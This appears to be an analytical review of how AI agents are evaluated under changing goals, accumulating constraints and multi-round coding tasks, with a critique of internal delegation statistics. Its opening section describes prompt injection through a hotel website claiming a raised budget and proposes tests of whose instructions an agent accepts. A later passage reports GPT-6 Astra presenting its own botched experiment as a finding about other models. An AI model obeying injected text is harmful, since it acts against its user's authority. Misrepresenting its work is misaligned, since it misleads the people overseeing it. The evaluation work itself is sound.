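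### Who may change the goal

An agent that accepts every new instruction would do well on most of these tests, but it would be dangerous to use. Suppose the agent arranging the trip opens a hotel's website and finds a sentence saying the user has raised the budget to €3,000. The agent should ignore this claim, because the hotel has no authority over the budget.

This makes the self-doubt that Wu and colleagues found harder to judge. They had told the models in the system prompt to expect corrections from the user, so ignoring one was a mistake. But the added statement that fixed many of these errors was a false claim, written in the model's own voice, that it had verified that the correction came from the user. If a scaffold added the same statement to every message, the agent would also be more likely to believe a false message.

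AGIBenchmark delivers its corrections through tool replies, which a malicious website could also use to send instructions to an agent. The agents were allowed to trust these corrections because the opening message told them to follow the notice and the current rules. They could also confirm the correction by rereading the task. SWE-Shift also uses authorised changes, and some of its scenarios check whether the agent stays within its authority.

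An evaluator could test this judgment directly by sending the same budget change from the user in one case and from the hotel's website in another. A good agent would adopt the new budget only when it came from the user. Scoring the two cases together would prevent an agent from doing well by obeying every message or ignoring them all.

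## When constraints and requirements accumulate

Users often add conditions without withdrawing any. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) reports on 8,728 sessions with a coding tool at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Users sent a follow-up in 43.5% of the sessions. According to labels assigned by models, 30.1% of first follow-ups added a constraint, 19.7% clarified a requirement and 17.9% extended what the program should do.

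Unlike replacing a goal, adding a condition leaves the aim and the old conditions in place. Suppose the agent arranging the conference trip finds 12 hotels that suit the venue and the budget, and pays for one that gives no refunds. The user then mentions needing a room with wheelchair access, which only 3 of the 12 have. If $S_n$ is the set of solutions that meet the first $n$ conditions, and $C_n$ is the set that meet condition $n$, then

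$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cap C_n$$

A new condition can rule out acceptable solutions but never add any. Suppose an agent books a hotel, and the user then adds a condition that only three hotels meet. Unless the agent happened to book one of those three, it now has to pay for a second hotel out of the same budget. The first booking was reasonable at the time, but it made the new condition more expensive to meet.

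An agent that fails a task in which requirements accumulate may have forgotten an earlier condition, been unable to find a plan that meets them all, or been held back by work it had already done.

### Instructions split across a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which a chat model gets its instructions a piece at a time. It takes 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and splits each into short pieces. The first piece gives the general request, and each later one adds a detail. Another model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message.

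One of the arithmetic problems asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. By the fourth message, the model has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so 3 hours looks right. The fifth message adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which leaves 12 an hour and changes the answer to 5 hours.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93% to 46% on database queries but only from 97% to 73% on Python functions. The new wording doesn't explain the drop, because models that received all the pieces as one list scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction.

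Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They defined aptitude $A$ as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability $U$ as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = P_{90} \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

If a success scores 100 and a failure scores 0, a model that solves a problem in five runs out of ten has an aptitude ($A$) and an unreliability ($U$) of 100. If it never solves the problem, both are 0. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task in a good run, but their scores varied much more from run to run.

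The models often answered before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those early answers. The two reasoning models in the study did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

Repeating the instructions helped only partly:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
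| All pieces in one list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Each message also repeated the earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| A final message restated every piece | 66.5% | 76.6% |

When the final message restated every detail, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it got the details in a single list. The conversation itself, including GPT-4o's earlier wrong answers, is a more likely cause of that gap than forgetting. The restatement raised its score by 17.5 points, but it also gave the model another attempt, so remembering more may not account for the whole gain.

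Newer models still show the effect, though less strongly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested the six kinds of task and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% before special training, and the training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss. The weakness therefore seems to depend a lot on training, and these results may not be a good guide to agents trained for long coding sessions.

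### Constraints that appear when a plan breaks them

When instructions are split across a conversation, the user eventually supplies every detail, but in practice people may mention a condition only when they see a plan that violates it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 307 household tasks built around this problem.

One task is to remove the wrinkles from a suit. The constraints might include "there is no iron at home", which comes from the world, and a worry about tools that produce high heat, which comes from the user. The agent sees neither at first, but it learns of both if it proposes using an iron. If it then proposes a hair dryer, it breaks the heat constraint, which it already knows about. The attempt ends when a plan meets every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when it goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint but still has no valid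 plan.

Liu and colleagues created the constraints by having models propose plans, turning the tools in those plans into restrictions, and repeating the process. The lightest version of the benchmark averages about 21 constraints per task, the middle one 41 and the heaviest 80. To count as accurate, a plan must meet every constraint and score at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Three models give these scores, and human reviewers generally agreed with them.

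In the middle version, meeting the constraints was often easier than producing a plan that worked:

| Model | Final plan met every constraint | Final plan was also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the ten models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 but was about half as accurate.

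Both measures fell steadily from the lightest version to the heaviest. Some of that decline would occur even if the agent had perfect memory, because more constraints leave fewer workable plans. Plan quality also fell from turn to turn within a task. But a task continues only while the agent has no valid plan, so later turns contain a larger share of hard tasks. The same selection effect can make an agent's hazard rate seem to change when it hasn't.

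To test for forgetting, Liu and colleagues added a list of all the known constraints to every turn. The share of valid plans typically rose by 5 to 15%, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models. When they instead told the agents which qualities their failed plans lacked, accuracy rose by around 10%, but the share of valid plans dropped by about 20% for the two proprietary models and 40% for the two open ones. The agents often fixed one weakness by breaking a condition they had already met.

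Combining user and world constraints was hardest. User constraints alone were harder than world constraints alone, probably because a preference often rules out many tools at once. For example, having no iron eliminates one tool, while avoiding high heat eliminates the iron, a steamer and a hair dryer. Although the middle version has almost equal numbers of each kind of constraint, GPT-5's plans triggered 3.3 user constraints per turn and only 1.2 world constraints.

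This result partly reflects how Liu and colleagues wrote the constraints. They based world constraints on individual tools and user constraints on broader qualities of those tools. But a user constraint can be much narrower, such as a request not to use one particular glue, and a world constraint can be very broad, such as a power cut.

### Surroundings that change during the work

AdaPlanBench keeps its hidden constraints fixed and reports violations reliably. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tests agents without either guarantee. The agents had to collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door.

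The researchers can adjust each difficulty separately. The agent sees only the five-by-five area around it, and up to 20% of what it sees may be wrong. It can use energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. Moves can fail, hazards can spread, the weather may change every 25 steps, and the agent may jump to another square every 50 steps. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities change, for example by making movement less reliable or making sensing use more energy.

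With all these difficulties active, the agents won the following shares of 50 games at each size:

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but the rankings mean little because, with 50 games, a score near 40% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Luck also affects the scores. By default, the map contains only two visible key fragments, and the third has to come from a hidden square or one of two special tiles. Each special tile produces a key only half the time, even when the agent has enough energy.

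The games are a weak test of adapting to changes in the agent's own abilities. Apart from Qwen's single win, successful games lasted an average of 23 to 85 steps, so most probably ended before the first such change, at step 100.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested the difficulties one at a time, with the others switched off, and found that different models were sensitive to different ones. This is a good way to isolate a cause, but they ran only five games per setting, which is enough to detect only large effects. Difficulties may also cause trouble in combination even if each is harmless alone. For example, an agent that can check a noisy reading may be unable to do so once sensing uses more resources.

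Changes between tasks test a different ability from changes during a task. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six versions of a large collection of tools, and the best system succeeded on 42.3% of tasks. The tools stayed fixed during each task, so the agents never had to salvage work they had already started.

### Software that grows over several rounds

In the household tasks, an agent can discard a plan without consequence because it has only written text, whereas a coding agent must keep its earlier work or put effort into replacing it.

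*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) had agents update established Python projects from one release to the next. In each of the 48 tasks, drawn from seven projects, the agent gets the old code and the notes for the next release. The human developers changed an average of 21 files to make the same update. Hidden tests, averaging 874 per task, check both the new features and the old behaviour.

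The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 completed one task fewer (22.9%), compared with its 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

Le and colleagues also give partial credit through Fix Rate, the share of initially failing tests that the agent fixes. The score drops to zero if the agent breaks any test of old behaviour. An agent that fixes 60 of 80 failing tests scores 75% if every test of old behaviour still passes and 0% if one of them fails.

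SWE-EVO shows that large updates are hard, but it provides little evidence about accumulating requirements. The agent gets all the requirements at once and builds on code written by people, so it never has to extend a design it chose before it saw later requirements. Le and colleagues also don't measure the quality of the agent's code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts each of its 36 problems with an empty folder. The agent writes a program, then extends it over three to eight rounds, with 196 rounds across all problems. It gets only the latest specification and its own code, not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe how the program should behave but leave its internal design to the agent.

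The hidden tests from earlier rounds still apply in later ones, so an unrepaired mistake in round two also causes failures in rounds three and four. Orlanski and colleagues therefore report three scores. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds, all the tests for the new requirements in 28.1%, and all the tests for the most basic new behaviour in 66.8%. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem.

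To measure code quality, they looked for repeated or wasteful lines, which they call verbosity, and for complicated code concentrated in a few functions, which they call erosion. Each function $f$ has a weight based on the number of independent paths through it, $CC(f)$, and its number of lines, $L(f)$:

$$m(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a 100-line function with 20 paths has a weight of 200. Ten 25-line functions with 4 paths each also have a combined weight of 200. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

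Erosion increased over the rounds in 77% of attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human projects. The agents' scores also rose several times faster per round than the human scores did per sampled code change. That comparison is less convincing, because one round can add a major feature while a human change may alter only a few lines of a mature program.

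Telling agents to avoid bad habits made their first versions cleaner but generally didn't stop the decline. These instructions also lowered GPT-5.5's share of fully correct rounds from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### A shortcut that fails in round three

One SlopCodeBench problem is to build a program that searches source code. In round one, it only has to find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files. Matches inside comments count, so treating each file as plain text works well. Round two adds JavaScript and C++, and the shortcut still works.

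Round three asks for patterns that follow the structure of the code. In the pattern `log($X)`, the symbol `$X` stands for one complete piece of code. Suppose the agent keeps its text search and turns `$X` into "any text up to a closing bracket". It then has to choose which bracket:

| Code to search | Correct value of `$X` | Stop at the first bracket | Stop at the last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
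| `log(total)` | `total` | `total` | `total` |
| `log(sum(a, b))` | `sum(a, b)` | `sum(a, b` | `sum(a, b)` |
| `log(a); log(b)` | `a`, then `b` | `a`, then `b` | `a); log(b` |

Either choice passes a simple test and fails another. The agent could add special cases, but the reliable solution is a parser, which works out how the brackets and expressions fit together.

Rewriting everything around a parser can also break earlier features. Many parsers ignore comments, so a search for "TODO:" that worked in round one may stop finding anything. The program has to keep the text search for old rules and use the parser for new ones. If the agent fails to handle nested brackets in round three, the tests for them will also prevent a perfect score in rounds four and five, even if its later features work.

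The text search was a sensible choice in round one, because building a parser for every simple search tool would usually waste time. The evaluator can measure how much trouble the choice caused later, but shouldn't treat it as a mistake the agent ought to have foreseen.

Untidy code also doesn't necessarily stop an agent from making the next change. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the next round's pass rate (−0.018) and only a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines had a stronger correlation with cost (0.502). Average cost per round more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, so early choices may affect cost before they affect the score.

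### Mistakes carried into later work

Two benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that undetected mistakes do more harm than poor design. FeatureArc has 73 tasks in which an agent extends one feature of an existing project over 2 to 10 stages. The agent keeps the same conversation throughout but never learns the results of the hidden tests.

Agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of attempts and the tests of the whole feature in 28.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Repeated chances of failure would produce most of this drop. An agent with a 62.7% chance of passing the first stage and about a 70% chance of passing each later one would get through three stages 31% of the time.

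The stronger evidence comes from stages that follow a failure. Agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% after failing one. Differences in task difficulty could explain some of this gap, so Wang and colleagues also compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. The gap was still large, at 72.6% after a pass and 29.0% after a failure. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

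That comparison still mixes stronger and weaker agents. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used a better control in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Agents start a new conversation for each request and don't find out whether their work passed.

Agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. If requests were independent, the drop would be even larger, because twenty requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. The 51% figure is higher partly because it includes chains in which the agent failed a request but repaired the damage before the end. Only 39% of chains had no failures.

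Cuadron and Gupta then kept the request the same and changed the code that agents had to build on. When the agents' earlier work had passed its tests, they did about 1 percentage point worse on average with their own code than with the developers' code. When that work contained an undetected mistake, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than with the developers' code. Telling agents only that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Starting a new conversation without that message didn't help.

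Agents broke things that already worked more often in BOBA than in FeatureArc, but BOBA's chains are much longer, and it also counts damage that the agent later repairs. Agents broke something at some point in 23 to 43% of BOBA chains, depending on the model. In FeatureArc, among the attempts where every stage's new features worked at first, 7.3% ended with something in the feature broken. BOBA's average of 35% per chain corresponds to about 2% per request, or 5 to 7% over a typical FeatureArc task.

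### Telling the causes apart

The designs of the four software benchmarks limit what each can explain:

| | SWE-EVO | SlopCodeBench | FeatureArc | BOBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | Human project | None | Human project | Human project |
| How requirements arrive | All at once | 3–8 rounds | 2–10 stages | 20 requests |
| Does the agent keep its conversation? | Yes, one task | No | Yes | No |
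| Tests of old behaviour | Existing tests | All tests from earlier rounds | Existing tests at each stage, whole feature at the end | All tests from earlier requests |
| Measures code quality? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Best result | 25% of tasks | 14.8% of rounds | 49.3% of features | 66.7% of chains |

Forgetting is hard to study in SlopCodeBench and BOBA because the agent loses the earlier specifications by design. If it breaks an old feature, it may never have had a chance to remember the specification. FeatureArc keeps the conversation, and compaction there was associated with a drop of only 5 to 6 points in later stages, compared with a 48-point gap between stages that followed a success and those that followed a failure. The small drop is consistent with the AdaPlanBench result that listing the known constraints did little for accuracy.

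AdaPlanBench gives the clearest evidence of a failure to replan, because the agent can see the constraints and has no finished work to preserve. BOBA best isolates the effect of earlier mistakes. None of the four benchmarks establishes how much an early design choice hinders later work. BOBA and FeatureArc start from projects that people had already organised, while SlopCodeBench lets the agent choose the design but doesn't compare it with an alternative.

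An evaluator could do that by restarting the search program at round three from several versions of the same work:

| Starting point for round three | If the agent does better, the likely problem was |
|---|---|
| Same code, with all earlier requirements repeated | Forgetting |
| Same design, with hidden mistakes repaired | Inherited errors |
| A parser-based program that passes the same earlier tests | The original design |
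| An empty folder, with all requirements given at once | The earlier code as a whole |

If the agent fails from every starting point, it probably can't find a solution that meets all the requirements, whatever it did earlier. The evaluator would need several attempts from each starting point. The number of tokens each attempt uses also matters, because an agent that passes round three from its original code may have used twice as many as one that started with the parser.

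## What happens in real delegated work

A researcher who gives an agent a job wants it done once, and can step in or change the request at any time. Records of this work cover long tasks and changing goals together, so their effects are hard to separate. Evaluators also can't rerun a company's real projects from several versions of the same code to find out why an agent failed.

Some of the most detailed records come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers were using coding agents up to August. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, published on 18 November, extends the figures to October.

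### How OpenAI estimated success

For the first report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 30 of 100 tasks are uncertain and agents succeed on 35 of the other 70, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, where Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do worse, so leaving them out may make agents look better than they are.

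OpenAI updated its method for the November report, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the success rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable. The November figures give the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
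| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's logistic curve to these figures gives rough time horizons. If the two groups count as 2.8-hour and 5.7-hour tasks (their geometric midpoints), the 50% horizon for unassisted work rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, compared with less than four months for the frontier models on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, though both of these figures require extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table.

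Success also depended heavily on the type of work. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unassisted on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. This gap of 54 percentage points is far larger than the 11-point gap between the two task-length groups in October.

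A change in what researchers delegate could therefore raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the agents. If monitoring and inference code were the only two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would raise success from 30% to 47%. In its first report, OpenAI sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks and found a shift of this kind, with monitoring growing notably since January. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise suggests that both stronger models and better choices about delegation could explain the rise in success.

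### What counts as an intervention

OpenAI's first report gives intervention rates but doesn't define an intervention. In articles about the second report, EconoTimes writes "without human intervention" and The Rundown AI writes "without anyone stepping in". Neither phrase makes clear whether a researcher who changes the request has intervened.

For example, a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods on one dataset. While the agent is working, the researcher might send any of these messages:

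| Message | What it reveals about the agent |
|---|---|
| "You loaded the wrong dataset." | It made a mistake and hadn't yet fixed it |
| "Yes, use the smaller model." | It asked a question, perhaps for good reason |
| "You can use more computing time." | It needed permission, which it may have been right to request |
| "Please test a second dataset too." | Nothing yet, because the researcher has changed the task |

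If every message counts as an intervention, the agent can't succeed unassisted in any of these cases, even if it handles the message perfectly. If only corrections count, it can still do so after the request for a second dataset. A count that doesn't separate these cases can't show whether agents are bad at the work, bad at adapting, or working for people who often change their minds.

The effect could be large. In the FeatureArc data from Tencent, the first follow-up added a constraint, clarified a requirement or extended the program in about 29% of sessions. If OpenAI's researchers changed their requests as often, and every change ruled out an unassisted success, a perfect agent would score only 71%. The October result of 46% would then mean that agents succeeded on about 65% of the unchanged tasks. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because many follow-ups at Tencent may have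 come after the agent had finished, and OpenAI might count those as new tasks.

Changing requests mid-task could also make agents look worse at long tasks, because researchers have more time to change their minds. If researchers changed 10% of the shorter tasks and 20% of the longer ones, success on the unchanged tasks would be 51% and 44%, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

Researchers may also intervene less because they are busy. For more than two-thirds of them, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, which left less time to watch each one. A researcher who would once have interrupted an agent to suggest a better method might now let it finish alone. This would raise the unassisted rate even though the agent was no better.

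Tasks that agents complete with help are also easy to mistake for failures. Agents completed 25% of complex inference coding tasks without help, and some of the remaining 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of … research tasks*, reports the entire 75% as failures.

OpenAI's first report suggests that this is common, since over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks had at least one intervention. If that were still true in October under the new method, a 35% unassisted rate would mean that agents completed more than 70% of these tasks with or without help. This may be why OpenAI could say in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of an intern allowed for human direction.

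Researchers find agents useful even when the agents need help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices. Researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so work can still count if the researcher sends a message during the task. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

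Anthropic also weights tasks by the time people would need to do them. An agent that completes ten 1-hour tasks but fails a 30-hour one succeeds on 91% of its tasks, which make up only 25% of the work. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore can't show which company has the better agents.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round of an evaluation in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its normal work. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, drafting short research articles. Epoch AI chose the tasks itself and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

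Each task had a rubric listing what an employee's work would need to include. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be content to let the model do the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task. The missing items may be the hardest, so a 65% score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check of whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the error.

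Agents generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on those that needed judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow, but crammed so much information into its own that the result was hard to read.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, none of which met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

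These results look much worse than OpenAI's 46%, but the choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. OpenAI's researchers can keep delegating tasks that agents do well, and every success raises the rate. Epoch AI's test helps identify what agents still can't do, but it would understate how much of the organisation's work they could take over.

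### How Naam calculated the gap

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task agents can handle inside companies. The argument rests on a ratio:

$$R = \frac{h_{80}\text{ inferred from benchmarks}}{h_{80}\text{ inside the company}}$$

Here $h_{80}$ is an agent's 80% horizon. For the numerator, Naam uses horizons inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a conversion estimates the horizon for a given score from models that have both an index score and a METR horizon. The denominator comes from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

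| Benchmark estimate or forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* forecast | 111 | 114 |
| Index estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from only two groups of tasks.

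The larger ratios are less convincing. If the 12-minute figure also applies to the first row, the matching model's benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours, or 33 times as long. The remaining factor of four in the 133-fold gap comes from using the best model's estimated horizon instead.

The 26.7-hour estimate also looks too high. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, several times the work week reported for frontier models in November. Dividing the work week by the same ratio gives an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, or 36 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the 33-fold gap is the better one to explain.

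Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is consistent with Naam's argument. It concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Neither finding shows whether the 41-fold ratio is correct, since agents could do much longer tasks than Naam estimates and still leave people with the work that limits overall progress.

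### How much the replies could explain

Naam responds to three objections: the index may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, and some real tasks may be impossible. What researchers choose to delegate also matters, as do differences in how METR and the companies measure tasks.

The index could mislead because a model's overall score may not match its ability at software work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. If the horizon doubled with every four points, for instance, using the overall score instead of the software score would overestimate Astra's horizon by a factor of 1.4. An error of that size would explain little of a 33-fold gap.

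Anthropic's lead doesn't seem large enough to explain much either. Epoch AI's October newsletter reported that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score, and that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1. In any case, the matching-model comparison concerns OpenAI's and Google's own models, so a better model at Anthropic wouldn't narrow that gap.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that if METR is right, OpenAI should show a similar effect, because its models are close enough to Anthropic's. But the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had almost levelled off while agent use rose sharply. This is a reason to doubt METR's explanation, although experiments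 also depend on computing power, and better agents might improve the experiments rather than increase their number.

Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate could raise or lower the ratio. If they hand over only tasks they expect an agent to finish, its internal horizon looks longer. Delegating harder work as agents improve makes the horizon look shorter and can hide progress. OpenAI's first report says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, but also more monitoring, which agents do well, so the overall effect is unclear.

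Impossible tasks could have a much larger effect, especially at 80% success. An agent might lack access to the data it needs, or a researcher might ask it to find an improvement that doesn't exist. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible at every length, METR's curve becomes

$$P(t) = (1-q)\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

and success can never exceed $1-q$. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, there is no length at which agents complete 80% of all tasks. Applying the new curve to OpenAI's figures gives these 80% horizons for the tasks that are possible:

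| Share of impossible tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the October horizon would be almost five times as long as in the first row, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 7-fold. Nobody has published the true share. It can't be above 21% for monitoring, since agents completed 79% of those tasks, but it could be higher for other kinds of work. Requests that change mid-task would have the same effect if OpenAI counts the changes as interventions, because no agent could then complete those tasks unassisted.

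This also weakens Naam's second claim, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted, because a fixed share of impossible tasks can hide most of the progress on the others. Between March and October, the horizon barely grows in the first row of the table but triples in the last, doubling about every 4.3 months, which is fairly close to METR's trend.

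How each organisation measures human time could explain even more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that such outsiders can take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's first report doesn't specify whether its estimates assume an outsider or one of its own researchers. If they assume an insider, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take an outsider 1 to 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to 2- to 7-fold.

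Success also means different things to benchmarks and companies, but this difference partly supports Naam. METR's March study of maintainers showed that work that passes automatic tests is often not good enough to use. If a company needs usable work and a benchmark only requires code that passes tests, the benchmark horizon exaggerates how long a task the company can delegate.

| Explanation | How much of the 33-fold gap it could explain |
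|---|---|
| Errors in the capability index | Probably less than a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic being far ahead | Almost none |
| Choice of what to delegate | Unknown, and could hide a larger gap |
| Impossible tasks and changed requests | A factor of 2 if they are 15% of tasks, almost 5 if they are 30% |
| Different people's time | A factor of 5 to 18 if OpenAI assumes an insider, otherwise little |
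| Stricter standards for success | Possibly a large factor, but one that supports Naam's argument |

Impossible tasks and differences in human time could together account for the whole gap, since even moderate factors of 4 and 8 multiply to 32. OpenAI could investigate both by paying people who have never seen its code to do a sample of the delegated tasks. This would give times comparable to METR's and help identify tasks that nobody could finish. OpenAI could also label each message researchers sent during those tasks as a correction, an answer, an approval or a new request.
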